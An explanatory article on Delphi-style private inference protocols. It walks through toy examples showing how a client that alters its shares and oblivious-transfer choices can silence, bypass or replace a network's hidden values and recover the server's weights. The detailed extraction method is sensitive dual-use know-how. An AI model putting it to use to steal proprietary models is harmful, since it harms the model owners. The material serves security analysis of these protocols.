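# How a cheating client can recover model weights from Delphi-style private inference protocols

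## How a Delphi-style protocol computes a prediction

Private inference uses cryptography to run a neural network on a user's input without revealing the input to the network's owner or the network to the user. The user's side, the *client*, holds the input and receives the prediction. The owner's side, the *server*, holds the weights, which are the trained numbers that determine what the network computes. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl et al., 2020) describes one such protocol, which several later groups used as their baseline.

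A Delphi-style protocol computes a prediction one layer at a time. Between layers, the client and the server each hold a random-looking number, called a *share*, for every value inside the network. Both shares are needed to recover the value. The security proof covers only semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A client that alters its shares can recover the server's weights. The attack consists of small changes to an honest run, so this section describes an honest run.

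### The two parties and the network

The protocol is meant to let the client learn the prediction while the server learns nothing. Sending the weights to the client or the input to the server would be much simpler, but *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018), the paper on Delphi's direct predecessor, explains why neither suits a company that sells predictions. If the client has the weights, the company has little left to sell, and the weights may reveal facts about the people in the training data. If the server receives the input, the user loses privacy, and the company may not want the data anyway, because a later breach could make it liable.

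The networks are mostly image classifiers that alternate linear layers with ReLU layers. A *linear layer* multiplies a vector y by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, giving Wy + b. Convolutions, which slide a small filter over an image, also fit this form. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) treats a convolution as a matrix with few non-zero entries, which repeat for every position of the filter. It also counts averaging and normalisation steps as linear, and merges neighbouring linear steps into one. *ReLU* keeps each positive value and replaces each negative value with zero. The last linear layer has no ReLU after it and outputs a *score* for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

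The protocol hides the weights and biases but leaves much of the architecture public. Both sides need to know the number of layers and their widths to exchange messages of the right size. Juvekar and colleagues' protocol hides the filter sizes and even which linear layers are convolutions, whereas MiniONN, an earlier protocol, reveals the filter sizes. An owner who also wanted to hide the widths could pad the network with dummy operations, which would increase the computation proportionally. An attacker therefore normally starts out knowing the layer sizes but not the weights and biases.

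Linear layers and ReLU layers suit different cryptographic tools. A linear layer that connects 1,024 inputs to 128 outputs needs 131,072 multiplications, while the ReLU after it needs 128 comparisons. Homomorphic encryption is efficient for multiplication by fixed numbers but not for comparisons, so Gazelle uses it for the linear layers. For the ReLUs, Gazelle uses garbled circuits, which handle comparisons efficiently but become very large when they have to multiply matrices. Delphi kept this arrangement.

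### Additive shares

The protocol does all its arithmetic modulo a fixed prime p, so every number lies between 0 and p − 1 and sums wrap around. *Circa* (Ghodsi, Jha and colleagues, 2021), which restates Delphi, uses the lower half of this range for zero and the positive numbers and the upper half for the negative numbers. With p = 101, for example, 99 represents −2. The protocol scales fractions to whole numbers, and p must be large enough for the sums that arise inside the network. Gazelle uses a 20-bit p, roughly a million.

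To share a value y, a party picks a random number r from 0 to p − 1. One side holds r and the other holds y − r. The two shares add up to y, but each share alone is equally likely to be any number in that range, so it reveals nothing about y. If either side adds 5 to its share, the hidden value rises by 5 and the other side can't tell. The server can therefore include a bias b by adding it to its own share. The client can also change the hidden value by adding to its share, and the attack relies on this.

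Multiplying a shared value by the weights takes more work. Suppose that the client holds r and the server holds y − r. Then

Wy = W(y − r) + Wr.

The server can compute the first term alone. The second term combines the server's weights with the client's random numbers, so neither side can compute it alone. It does not depend on the input y, however, so the two parties can compute it together in advance. Delphi therefore has a *preprocessing phase*, before the client has its input, and an *online phase* afterwards. *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN Transformations* describes the same preparation in MiniONN, an earlier protocol in which the two sides store shares of W times the client's random share before any input exists.

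### Preprocessing a linear layer

A homomorphic encryption scheme lets someone without the secret key compute on encrypted numbers. Delphi only needs the server to be able to add encrypted numbers together and multiply an encrypted number by one it knows, with the results still encrypted. *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (2023) gives the order of the first messages. The client sends the server its public keys. For each linear layer, the client draws a random vector r and the server draws a random vector s. The client sends Enc(r), the encryption of r. The server multiplies this by the layer's weight matrix W, subtracts s and returns the result, which the client decrypts to get Wr − s.

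That vector will be the client's share of the layer's output. The client receives this share before it knows what input it will submit. It can prepare every layer this way because none of the random vectors depends on the input.

The vector r will hide the client's data from the server in the online phase, while s hides the weights from the client now. Without s, a client that chose r = (1, 0, …, 0) would decrypt the first column of W, and it could get the whole matrix with one such request per column. Both masks must be new for every *query* (one complete run of the protocol). If the server reused s with two different vectors r, the client could cancel s by subtracting one reply from the other. If the client reused r for two inputs, the server could subtract the masked inputs and see how the inputs differ.

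Ciphertexts in these schemes contain random noise, which grows with each operation, and the noise in the server's reply can also leak information about the weights used to compute it. Juvekar and colleagues point out that the encryption must therefore protect the server's input as well as the client's, and they built a special decryption protocol to do this.

### Preprocessing a ReLU layer

A *garbled circuit* lets two parties compute a function of their inputs without showing each other the inputs. The parties first express the function as a circuit of logic gates that work on single bits. One party, the garbler, picks two random strings, called *labels*, for every wire, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1. The garbler then encrypts each gate's truth table so that one label from each input wire decrypts only the correct label for the output wire. The other party, the evaluator, receives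 one label for each of the circuit's input wires and works forward gate by gate. It reaches the output labels without learning which bits they stand for. In Delphi, the server garbles and the client evaluates.

Write x for the linear layer's output Wy, and r′ for the mask that the client has drawn for the next linear layer. The circuit for one ReLU takes three numbers: the client's share of x, the server's share of x, and the matching entry of r′. As Ghodsi and colleagues describe it, the circuit

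1. adds the two shares, and subtracts p if the sum has run past the modulus, which gives x;
2. compares x with p/2 to find out whether it stands for a positive or a negative number;
3. passes on x if it is positive and 0 if it is negative;
4. subtracts r′, again modulo p.

So x does exist inside the circuit for a moment, but only in the form of labels that the client cannot interpret.

The client still needs labels for its own two numbers, the share Wr − s and the mask r′. It gets them through *oblivious transfer*, in which the server puts in two labels, the client puts in one bit, and the client receives the label for that bit. The server does not learn the bit, and the client does not learn the other label. If the client had both labels for each wire, it could evaluate the circuit on inputs of its choice and compare the results. If the server learned the client's bits, r′ would hide nothing.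 The two parties run one transfer for every bit of both numbers, and they can do this during preprocessing because both numbers are available then. The server cannot check that the client's bits match the numbers it is supposed to hold, and the attack uses this.

In *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference* (2022), the server sends the garbled circuits to the client just before the oblivious transfers. Afterwards, the server stores its masks s and the key to the circuits' input and output labels, while the client stores its masks r, the circuits and the labels for its own inputs.

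The client has to store a large set of garbled circuits, which it can't reuse because each inference needs its own. Ghodsi and colleagues put one ReLU circuit at 17.2 kilobytes, and the circuits for one inference with ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, at close to 5 gigabytes, or about 290,000 circuits. *CryptoNite* (2021) gives 5.3 gigabytes for the same network on one small photograph. It proposes having the client do the garbling instead, which greatly reduces what the client has to store.

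### The online phase

When the client has its input y, the rest goes as follows.

1. The client sends y − r to the server.
2. The server computes W(y − r) + s. This is its share of x, because adding the client's share Wr − s cancels both masks and leaves Wy.
3. The server sends the client the labels for the bits of its share.
4. The client evaluates the garbled circuits, using these labels and the ones it obtained in preprocessing. The output labels stand for ReLU(x) − r′.
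5. The client sends the output labels to the server, which decodes them.

The server now holds the next layer's input minus r′, and the client holds r′. This is the same arrangement as after step 1, so the parties continue from step 2 with the next layer's weights.

The client handles only labels in steps 4 and 5, so it cannot read the number ReLU(x) − r′. If it could, it would add r′, which it knows, and learn ReLU(x), a value from inside the network. The server can read the number but does not know r′, so it cannot recover ReLU(x) either.

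The linear part of the online phase uses no encryption. Step 2 is an ordinary matrix multiplication modulo p, which the server can run on a graphics processor. *DELPHI*, the conference talk slides by Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues, presents a second optimization. The server can retrain the network with some of its ReLUs replaced by squaring, which is much more efficient to compute on shares. The most efficient of these mixed networks lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. A network that keeps all its ReLUs uses only the steps above.

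After the last linear layer, the server sends its share of the scores to the client, which adds its own share to recover the scores. This step needs no circuit. *MUSE*, a slide deck by Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues on a later protocol from much the same group, shows this final step for all protocols based on additive shares. *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference* instead describes the final message as an encrypted prediction that the client decrypts. In both descriptions, only the client reads the result. The slides also point out that every layer adds a round of interaction, whereas ordinary inference takes one request and one reply. A deep network therefore gives the client many opportunities to send messages.

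### A toy network, modulo 101

A network small enough to run by hand shows how the protocol adds and removes masks. It has two inputs, two hidden values, one score and no biases. The first weight matrix W₁ has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), and the second layer is the single row w₂ = (1, −2). The modulus is 101, so the numbers from 51 to 100 represent −50 to −1.

The client's input is (3, 4). Without any cryptography, the first layer gives 2·3 − 4 = 2 and 3 + 3·4 = 15. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the score is 2 − 2·15 = −28, which the protocol must also produce.

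In preprocessing the client draws r = (10, 20) and the server draws s = (5, 7). The server computes under encryption

W₁r − s = (20 − 20 − 5, 10 + 60 − 7) = (−5, 63),

and the client decrypts (96, 63), since −5 and 96 are the same number modulo 101. For the second layer the client draws r′ = (60, 90) and the server draws 20. The client's share of the score is then 60 − 180 − 20 = −140, or 62 modulo 101.

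Seven bits can represent any number below 101, so each of the two ReLU circuits has seven wires for the client's share and seven for its next mask. This makes 28 oblivious transfers in total, one for each of these wires. For the first circuit, the client requests the labels for 96 (1100000 in binary) and 60 (0111100).

Now the client brings in its input. It sends the server (3 − 10, 4 − 20) = (−7, −16), which is (94, 85) modulo 101. The server computes

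W₁(y − r) + s = (−14 + 16 + 5, −7 − 48 + 7) = (7, −48),

so its share is (7, 53). The hidden values are the sums of the two shares: 96 + 7 = 103, which is 2, and 63 + 53 = 116, which is 15.

The garbled circuits do this addition without revealing the sums to either party. The first circuit computes 2, keeps it because it lies in the lower half of the range, and subtracts 60, which gives −58, or 43. The second computes 15, keeps it, and subtracts 90, which gives −75, or 26. The server decodes (43, 26), applies w₂ and adds its mask: 43 − 52 + 20 = 11. It sends 11 to the client, which adds its own 62 and gets 73, which represents −28.

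The ReLUs changed nothing in this run, because both hidden values were positive. Had the client's input been (1, 4), the client's share would still have been (96, 63), because the client obtained it before the protocol used the input. The server's share would have been (3, 51). The first circuit would have computed 96 + 3 = 99, which represents −2, and replaced it with 0, and the score would have been −26.

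Without the ReLUs, the two layers multiply out to the single row (0, −7), so the first entry of the input has no effect, and (3, 4) and (1, 4) both score −28. An outsider who studied the scores could learn that row but could not separate it into W₁ and w₂. With the ReLUs, the layers do not merge, and the score depends on them in a more complicated way.

### How Gazelle differs

Gazelle uses the same tools and the same kind of shares, but it does its homomorphic encryption online, at each layer. At the start of a linear layer, the client encrypts its share of the layer's input and sends it to the server. (For the first layer, the client's share is the whole input and the server's is zero.) The server adds its own share under the encryption to get an encryption of the full input, then applies the weights, adds a random mask, and sends the ciphertext back. The client decrypts it to get its share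 of x, and the mask determines the server's share.

A garbled circuit then computes the ReLU. The server can garble it in advance because the circuit depends only on the architecture, but the oblivious transfers must wait until the client decrypts its share. For 1,000 ReLUs, Juvekar and colleagues measured 5.43 megabytes of traffic in advance and 1.68 megabytes online. In Gazelle, the server supplies the new mask and the client receives the masked output, which is the reverse of Delphi. The client encrypts this new share, and the next layer begins. Because every layer starts from a fresh ciphertext, noise doesn't build up across layers and so doesn't limit the network's depth.

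In the toy network the client would send an encryption of (3, 4), and the server would turn it into an encryption of (2, 15). If the server then happened to subtract the mask (7, 53), the client would decrypt (96, 63), the same share as in the Delphi run. (Juvekar and colleagues add the mask where Chen and Fan, in their account of such protocols, subtract it. The Delphi slides likewise write the masked input as a sum and the Delphi restatements as a difference. The signs are a matter of convention, as long as the masks cancel.)

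Gazelle's arrangement is slow. For one ResNet-32 inference, Lehmkuhl and colleagues report about 82 seconds and 600 megabytes of communication with Gazelle, compared with about 13 seconds and 350 megabytes once Delphi has moved the encryption into preprocessing. The change also affects when the client supplies its numbers for each ReLU. During the query, a Gazelle client feeds its share of x into the circuit and then encrypts its share of the output for the next layer. A Delphi client supplies its two numbers, Wr − s and r′, through the oblivious transfers before it has an input.

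## What a semi-honest security proof promises

Delphi's security theorem guarantees that a client that follows the protocol learns nothing about the weights beyond what the prediction reveals. This guarantee does not extend to a client that alters its shares, because the theorem uses the semi-honest definition of security, which covers only parties that follow the protocol.

### Security by simulation

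It is hard to define what it means for the client to learn nothing about the weights, because the prediction itself reveals something about them and the client may already know other things about the network. Lindell (2017) explains the standard solution in *How To Simulate It*, which is to compare a real run of the protocol with a fake run that contains no secrets.

The client's *view* of a run consists of its input, its random numbers and every message it receives. A *simulator* is an efficient program that gets only the client's input and output and has to produce a fake view. Write f(W, y) for the prediction that a network with weights W gives for the input y. The protocol is secure against a semi-honest client if there is a simulator Sim such that, for every W and y,

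View(W, y) ≈ Sim(y, f(W, y)).

The sign ≈ means no efficient program can tell the two sides apart noticeably better than by guessing. The client could run the simulator on its own computer, using only its input and its prediction. It could then work out from the fake messages anything it can work out from the real ones, so the real messages give it no further information.

A prediction is not random, so the proof only has to show that the protocol gives the right output and that a simulator can fake each party's view separately. Functions with random outputs need a more complicated definition that covers both parties' outputs together.

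### Delphi's theorem

Mishra and colleagues describe Delphi as a system in which two parties run an inference without revealing either party's data. Its security theorem assumes that at most one party is corrupt and that the corrupt party still follows every instruction. The network's architecture is public. If the encryption, garbled circuits and oblivious transfer are secure, the theorem guarantees that two simulators exist, one that produces the client's view from the client's input and prediction, and one that produces the server's view from the weights alone, since the server gets no output.

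In the toy network, the client's simulator receives the input (3, 4) and the score 73, which represents −28, but no weights. It draws the client's masks r and r′ at random, as an honest client would. In the real run, the client decrypted W₁r − s = (96, 63). The server's mask s is random and the client never sees it, so this pair was equally likely to be any pair of numbers from 0 to 100. The simulator can therefore pick a pair at random, and it picks the client's share of the score in the same way.

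The simulator must also fake the garbled circuits. Their security guarantees that it can build a fake circuit, with one label for each input wire, that looks real to any efficient program. Finally, it must fake the server's last message. If it picked 62 as the client's share of the score, this message must be 73 − 62 = 11 for the fake run to end in the correct score. The simulator never used W₁ or w₂, so the client's view cannot contain any information about them beyond what the score reveals.

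This simulation depends on the client following the protocol. Each of the client's steps is then predictable, and the last message must lead to f(W, y), where y is the input given to the simulator. If the client deviates, the run may produce a different value, which the simulator cannot compute.

### The malicious definition

A *malicious* party may do anything an efficient program can do. Simulating its view from its input and output no longer makes sense, because the party may ignore the input it was given. The definition for malicious parties therefore compares the protocol with an ideal world in which the two parties never exchange messages. Lindell describes this ideal world step by step. For private inference, it works as follows.

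1. The server gives its weights W to a trusted third party.
2. The client gives the trusted party any input y′ it likes, or aborts.
3. The trusted party computes f(W, y′) and sends it to the client.

The protocol is secure if, for every efficient attack on the real protocol, some efficient attacker in the ideal world achieves the same result. That attacker can choose its input and read the prediction, and it has no other contact with the weights. (The full definition also lets a cheating party withhold the other party's output, which matters little here because the server receives none.)

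A proof of this kind needs a more capable simulator. It must work out the client's effective input y′ from the client's messages, submit y′ to the trusted party, and then fake a run that fits the answer.

*SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives a mixed definition for private inference called *client-malicious security*, which it credits to the earlier Muse paper. The definition assumes that the server is semi-honest but lets the client do anything. The client's simulator can submit inputs to f and read the results, but never receives the weights. Several later protocols meet this definition by attaching check values to the client's shares.

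The Muse paper, by Srinivasan and colleagues, argues that a service has one server but many clients, with different set-ups and incentives, and that clients can easily stay anonymous. In Xu and colleagues' summary of the argument, a reputable organisation usually maintains the server, but nobody can expect thousands of arbitrary clients all to follow the protocol. This threat model does not protect a client against a server that cheats.

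### Why the theorem does not cover altered shares

A *shift* is the amount that a cheating client adds to one of its shares. The argument that Delphi's theorem does not cover this client has three premises.

1. The theorem covers clients that follow the instructions, whatever their input and whatever the weights.
2. The instructions require the client to enter two particular numbers into each ReLU circuit: the share it decrypted, and the mask it encrypted for the next layer.
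3. A client that makes a shift enters a different number.

Given the definition of semi-honest security and how the protocol works, the theorem does not cover a client that makes a shift. The attack therefore does not contradict the theorem or reveal a mistake in its proof.

However, the argument does not show that the client learns anything, because a protocol may resist some kinds of cheating that its proof doesn't cover. For example, Srinivasan and colleagues point out that garbled circuits already protect Delphi's online phase against malicious clients. To show that a protocol is insecure against a cheating client, someone has to find an attack.

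Lindell gives an example in which a very small deviation is enough. An oblivious transfer protocol for a pair of secret bits uses a function that anyone can compute but only the sender can reverse. The receiver sends the sender two values. For the bit it wants, the receiver picks a random number and sends the function's output on that number. It picks the other value directly, without knowing which input would produce it. The sender reverses the function on both values and uses the results to mask its two bits. The receiver knows only one of those results, so it can unmask only the bit it wants.

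Lindell proves this protocol secure against semi-honest parties, then shows that a cheating receiver can break it. If the receiver makes both values by applying the function to numbers it knows, it can unmask both bits. The sender can't detect this, because the two values look just as random as before.

Assuming honest behaviour can also make a task trivial. Two semi-honest parties can toss a fair coin by letting one of them toss it and report the result. Semi-honest security is still a common first step in designing stronger protocols, and Lindell sees a use for it between parties that essentially trust each other but don't want a record of their input to end up elsewhere. A company that sells predictions to strangers does not trust its clients in this way.

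### Is a shift just an unusual input?

Both definitions allow any input, so the shifts would gain the client nothing if each shifted run matched an honest run on some other input. One could object that they do match, and that the client is only submitting a strange input indirectly.

In the toy network, some shifts do match an honest input. Suppose the client submits (3, 4) and adds 1 to the first hidden value before the ReLU, so that the hidden values are (3, 15) instead of (2, 15). The honest input (90, 76) gives the same hidden values modulo 101. But the client can calculate this input only if it knows W₁, which it is trying to recover. Lindell raises a similar problem about correctness. He argues that a definition would be poor if it called a result correct whenever some input would explain it, because that input may be hard to find, or easy to find only for someone who already knows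 the other party's secret.

In general, no input produces the shifted hidden values. The toy network's first layer is an exception because it has as many outputs as inputs and its matrix is invertible modulo 101. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, most combinations of hidden values do not come from any input. After a ReLU, hidden values in an honest run are never negative, but a shift can make them negative.

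A second toy network settles the objection. It has the same two hidden values in swapped order, so its first matrix has the rows (1, 3) and (2, −1) and its second layer is (−2, 1). It computes the same sum in a different order, so it gives the same score as the original for every input. If the client submits (3, 4) and adds 1 to the first hidden value after the ReLU, the original network's score rises from −28 to −27, while the swapped network's score falls to −30.

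In the ideal world, the trusted party gives the same answers for both networks, whatever the client submits, so no simulator can determine whether the fake run should end in −27 or −30. A protocol that allows this shift does not meet the definition of malicious security, although its semi-honest proof is still correct.

In Chen and Fan's notation, an honest client's prediction is a function of the input alone, while a cheating client's prediction also depends on two sets of numbers, the shifts before and after every non-linear layer. The cheating client can choose the input and all the shifts, so it can evaluate a function that the trusted party would never compute for it.

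A protocol can also, by design, let the client supply the input to a middle layer. In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), the client submits not text but a hidden state, which is the output of one of a language model's layers. A malicious client could submit a hidden state that no text produces and might learn about the weights from the result. The proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the hidden state comes from text without revealing the text. Standard malicious security would not be enough, because its ideal world would accept such a hidden state as an ordinary input.

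### Three borderline clients

The semi-honest theorem covers a client that follows the protocol but picks a strange input, because it holds for every input, whether a holiday photograph, random noise or an image designed to probe the network. Hazay and Lindell (2010) discuss a related technicality in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*. Under the usual definitions, a protocol can be secure against malicious parties without being secure against semi-honest ones. Malicious security does imply semi-honest security if the definition allows a semi-honest party to replace the input it was given.

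The theorem permits the client to learn something that the same network would not reveal in ordinary arithmetic. If the client of the toy network submits (26, 0), the hidden values are 52 and 26. The circuit treats 52 as negative because it lies in the upper half of the range, and replaces it with 0. The score is then −52, or 49 modulo 101, whereas ordinary arithmetic would give 52 − 52 = 0. This breaches neither definition if f is the function computed modulo 101.

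*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes an attack by a client that follows the protocol. The client changes an image in small steps, keeping each change that lowers the score of the correct class, until the network misclassifies the image. An attacker could use this to make a face-recognition system identify them as an administrator. The attack needs 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier methods that use only inputs and outputs. The paper calls this client malicious, but the client only submits crafted inputs, which the trusted party would also accept. A proof of malicious security would therefore not rule the attack out. The paper's defence changes what the network computes by adding noise to its features and scores.

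A client that picks non-random masks breaks the rules, even if it uses them consistently, because the semi-honest theorem assumes that the client draws its random numbers as instructed. Lindell warns that choosing them any other way may completely break a protocol, and that some natural protocols have this weakness.

In Delphi, a badly chosen mask r mostly harms the client. If the client of the toy network picks r = (1, 0), the server's mask s still hides the first column of W₁, but the server receives y − (1, 0) in the online phase and can read the client's input. This argument is not part of the theorem, and it applies only to the masks. The client also draws random numbers for its encryption keys and the oblivious transfers, and Lindell's attack on the oblivious transfer shows how much can go wrong when such numbers are badly chosen.

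A client can cheat by using one mask in one step and a different one in the next. An honest client with suitable random numbers could have sent any one of its messages, but not all of them together. In the toy network, the client might encrypt the mask 60 for the second layer but request the labels for 59 when it prepares the ReLU circuit. The second layer would then receive 3 instead of 2 as its first input. This is the shift that separated the two toy networks, so the client gains information that it could not get in the ideal world.

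Lindell's lecture slides *Session 4* (2015) list this sort of behaviour among the basic things that can go wrong with malicious parties, who may use shares other than those the protocol defines or feed arbitrary inputs into oblivious transfer. The semi-honest theorem does not cover such behaviour, but a protocol that meets the malicious definition must detect the inconsistency or make it useless to the cheating party.

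### What even a perfect protocol gives away

In the ideal world, the client can still request and receive many predictions. Each prediction depends on the weights, so the client can try to reconstruct the network from its inputs and outputs alone. This is *black-box extraction*, and it works just as well against an ordinary prediction service without any cryptography. No security proof for the protocol can rule it out. The owner can limit the number of queries or reveal less in each answer, for example by returning only the predicted class instead of all the scores.

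Chen and Fan adopt an earlier classification of extraction attacks by the attacker's goal. The least demanding goal is a copy that performs the same task about as accurately as the original. In a *fidelity* attack, the attacker wants a copy that usually agrees with the original on some set of inputs, even where the original is wrong. *Functionally equivalent extraction* produces a network that gives the same output as the original for every input. *Exact extraction* recovers all the original weights.

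Black-box extraction from an ordinary service can achieve functional equivalence at best, because different weights can define the same function, as in the swapped toy network. Scaling the weights can also preserve the function. Suppose the second row of W₁ is doubled to (2, 6) and the matching weight in the second layer is halved, so that w₂ = (1, −1). For the input (3, 4), the hidden values are now 2 and 30, and the score is still 2 − 30 = −28. This works because doubling a number before the ReLU has the same effect as doubling it afterwards. A network with thousands of hidden values has an enormous number of such equivalents.

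(In modular arithmetic, the scaled network matches the original only while no number leaves its half of the range. The input (26, 0) would tell them apart, with a score of 0 instead of 49. No input can reveal the order of the hidden values.)

A client that shifts hidden values does not face this limit. Adding 1 to the second hidden value after the ReLU lowers the original network's score by 2 and the scaled network's score by 1. The client also learns the order of the hidden values, because it holds a separate share for each position. It can also learn about a hidden value that is negative for every possible input. The ReLU always turns such a value into 0, so the weights that produce it do not affect honest outputs, but a large enough shift before the ReLU makes it positive. Srinivasan and colleagues report that their attack recovers the weights perfectly, while the best black-box attack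 approximates them. Chen and Fan also aim for exact extraction, but their method measures each weight with a small numerical error.

A functionally equivalent network is as good as the original for someone who only wants to copy the service. The greater practical danger of shifts is that they make extraction take much less effort and allow it to work on much deeper networks.

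## How a client changes hidden values by altering its shares

A Delphi client can add a number of its choice to any hidden value at two points, just before the ReLU and just after it. It can do this because it supplies two of the three inputs to each ReLU circuit, its share of x and its mask for the next layer, and the server sees neither. The client can't read the hidden value it changes, and it sees the effect only in the score at the end of the run.

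### Adding to a value before the ReLU

Write c for the client's share of x, which is Wr − s. The server's share is then x − c. An honest client requests the circuit labels for c. A cheating client picks a shift δ and requests the labels for c + δ, so the circuit computes

(c + δ) + (x − c) = x + δ.

The client doesn't need to know x or W to change a hidden value. In the toy network, where the first hidden value is 2, the client might request the labels for 99 instead of 96. The circuit then adds the server's share, 7, and gets 106, which is 5 modulo 101.

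### Adding to a value after the ReLU

The client changes the ReLU's output by using two different numbers where the protocol calls for the same mask twice. It can't add to the output directly because it never handles the output as a number.

Write z for the ReLU's output, and W′ and s′ for the next layer's weights and the server's mask there. In preprocessing, the client encrypts r′ and gets back W′r′ − s′. It should then enter r′ into the ReLU circuit, but it enters r′ − δ′. The circuit subtracts this number from z, so the server decodes z − r′ + δ′. The server applies its weights and adds s′ as usual. The two shares of the next layer's output now add up to

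W′(z − r′ + δ′) + s′ + W′r′ − s′ = W′(z + δ′).

The next layer processes z + δ′ instead of z. The client could get the same result by encrypting r′ + δ′ and entering r′, because only the difference between the two numbers matters.

With both shifts, and with the bias b included, a layer that receives the vector h passes on

ReLU(Wh + b + δ) + δ′.

Here δ and δ′ are vectors with one entry for each hidden value. The client can set each entry separately, in every layer, because each hidden value has its own shares and circuit.

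### Why the server notices nothing

Encryption and oblivious transfer hide from the server everything that depends on the client's secret numbers, except the masked input y − r and the numbers the server decodes from the circuits' output labels.

A client's masked input is equally likely to be any vector modulo p, whether or not the client cheats. The same is true of the number the server decodes after a ReLU, z − r′ + δ′, because for any z and δ′, exactly one value of r′ gives each possible result. In the toy network, the server decodes 43 for the first hidden value in the honest run and 44 if the client adds 1 after the ReLU. Each number has a probability of 1 in 101 in both cases, so the server cannot use it to detect cheating.

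This argument assumes that the client draws its masks at random. A cheating client has a reason to do so even if it doesn't care about hiding its input. If it set r′ to zero, the server would decode the shifted values themselves, and a layer full of identical large numbers would look suspicious.

In private inference the server receives no output, so it can't see that a shifted run has produced a meaningless score, though it can see how many queries a client makes. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) examines the argument, sometimes made for semi-honest protocols, that cheating would show in the results. It describes attacks on protocols that train a model on several parties' data. These attacks carry essentially no risk of detection, even though the parties can test the accuracy of the finished model.

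### The client's messages, one by one

The table lists everything that a Delphi client sends or chooses in a run, apart from its encryption keys.

| Message | What a cheating client can do | Effect inside the network | Check by the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted mask for the first layer | Encrypt one vector and subtract another from its input later | The network processes a different input | None |
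| Encrypted mask for a later layer | Encrypt a different vector from the one it enters into the ReLU circuit | Shift after the previous ReLU | None |
| Oblivious-transfer choices for its share of x | Request the labels for c + δ | Shift before the ReLU | None |
| Oblivious-transfer choices for its next mask | Request the labels for r′ − δ′ | Shift after the ReLU | None |
| First online message, y − r | Send any vector | The network processes a different input | None |
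| Output labels of the ReLU circuits | Send other strings | None, because the server can't decode them | The server knows both valid labels for each wire |

The client gains nothing by changing its input, since it may submit any input anyway. That leaves the second, third and fourth rows, which all concern preprocessing. Srinivasan and colleagues also locate the weakness there, because nothing forces the client to use the same numbers in the oblivious transfers that it received or chose earlier in preprocessing.

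Oblivious transfer can't supply this commitment because a basic transfer doesn't check whether the client's choice is correct. It handles each bit separately, and the server doesn't know c, which the client decrypted on its own computer. A check would have to connect the linear layer's encrypted reply with the bits in the transfers, without revealing either to the server. Later protocols add such a check to authenticated shares.

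The client can't alter output labels as easily as it alters its shares. When it evaluates a garbled circuit, it gets only one of the two labels for each output wire. The other is a long random string that it has never seen. To change the decoded number, the client would have to guess that string, and a wrong guess would give the server something that matches neither label. This is why Delphi's online phase resists malicious clients even though its preprocessing doesn't. The protection depends on the client returning whole labels. If the client decoded the result and sent back a plain number, it could add to that number before sending it.

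The client can do little with the server's messages. It can ignore the last one or add something to the score it computes, but that only changes a number on its own computer.

#### The client picks its shifts before the run goes online

A Delphi client requests its labels during preprocessing, so it must choose every shift for that run before it sends its masked input. It can still choose the input after fixing the shifts, and it can choose new shifts for the next query once it has seen the score.

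A Gazelle client can choose its shifts later, during the query, because that is when it supplies its numbers. It can add δ to its share of x before the ReLU circuit, and δ′ to its share of the output before encrypting that share for the next layer. Chen and Fan describe shifts in this more direct form.

The extra freedom doesn't help a Gazelle client much. Each share it sees during inference is uniformly random to it, so it learns nothing from layer 3 that would help it pick a shift for layer 4. In both protocols, the client can learn what its shifts did only from the final result.

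### Silencing, bypassing and replacing

The client doesn't know the hidden value it is shifting, so an arbitrary shift isn't very useful by itself. A large shift, however, has a predictable effect on a whole range of hidden values, so the client can use it to control what the ReLU does.

To *silence* a hidden value, the client subtracts a number large enough to make it negative for any plausible x, so the ReLU outputs 0. Suppose the client of the toy network submits (3, 4), which makes the hidden values 2 and 15, and wants to silence the first. It subtracts 40 from its share and requests the labels for 56 instead of 96. The circuit adds the server's 7 and gets 63, which represents −38. It replaces this with 0 and subtracts the mask 60, and the server decodes 41. The second hidden value is unchanged, so the server decodes 26 for it as before. The server computes 41 − 52 + 20 = 9, and the client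 adds 62 to get 71, which represents −30. The honest score was −28, so the first hidden value contributed 2.

To *bypass* a ReLU, the client adds a large number before it and subtracts the same number afterwards. If Δ is large enough to make x + Δ positive,

ReLU(x + Δ) − Δ = x.

Negative values now pass through the ReLU unchanged. For example, the input (1, 4) has hidden values −2 and 13. An honest run replaces −2 with 0 and gives a score of −26. The cheating client adds 40 to its first share, 96, and requests the labels for 136, which is 35 modulo 101. To subtract the 40 again after the ReLU, it enters 60 + 40 = 100 as its mask. The circuit computes 35 + 3 = 38, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and subtracts 100 to get −62, or 39. For the second value, the server decodes 13 − 90 = −77, or 24. The server then computes 39 − 48 + 20 = 11, and the client gets 11 + 62 = 73, or −28, which is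 the score the two layers would give with no ReLU between them.

Srinivasan and colleagues build their attack on this operation. Extraction is hard in large part because a ReLU erases information about the layer before it. To bypass every ReLU and reduce the network to a purely linear one, a client must use the matching shifts at every hidden value.

To *replace* a hidden value, the client silences it and then adds the value it wants. Chen and Fan use this to set the input of a chosen layer. In the toy network, suppose that the client submits (3, 4), silences both hidden values and replaces the first with 40. It makes these entries:

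| | First hidden value | Second hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest share | 96 | 63 |
| Share entered | 56 | 23 |
| Value in the circuit before the ReLU | −38 | −25 |
| Mask encrypted | 60 | 90 |
| Mask entered | 20 | 90 |
| Number the server decodes | 81 | 11 |
| Input to the second layer | 40 | 0 |

The server computes 81 − 22 + 20 = 79, and the client adds 62 to get 141, which is 40 modulo 101. This result is 40 times the first entry of w₂, a weight the client was not supposed to see. Full weight recovery builds on runs like this one.

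The first layer and the client's input no longer affect the result. If the input were (1, 4), the hidden values would be −42 and −27 after the shifts, and the ReLUs would still output zeros. In a deep network, the client can cut off all the earlier layers in the same way and feed any later layer a vector of its choice, even one with negative entries.

The client can also combine these operations within a layer without making extra queries. For example, it can set most of the hidden values to zero, replace one and bypass the ReLU for another.

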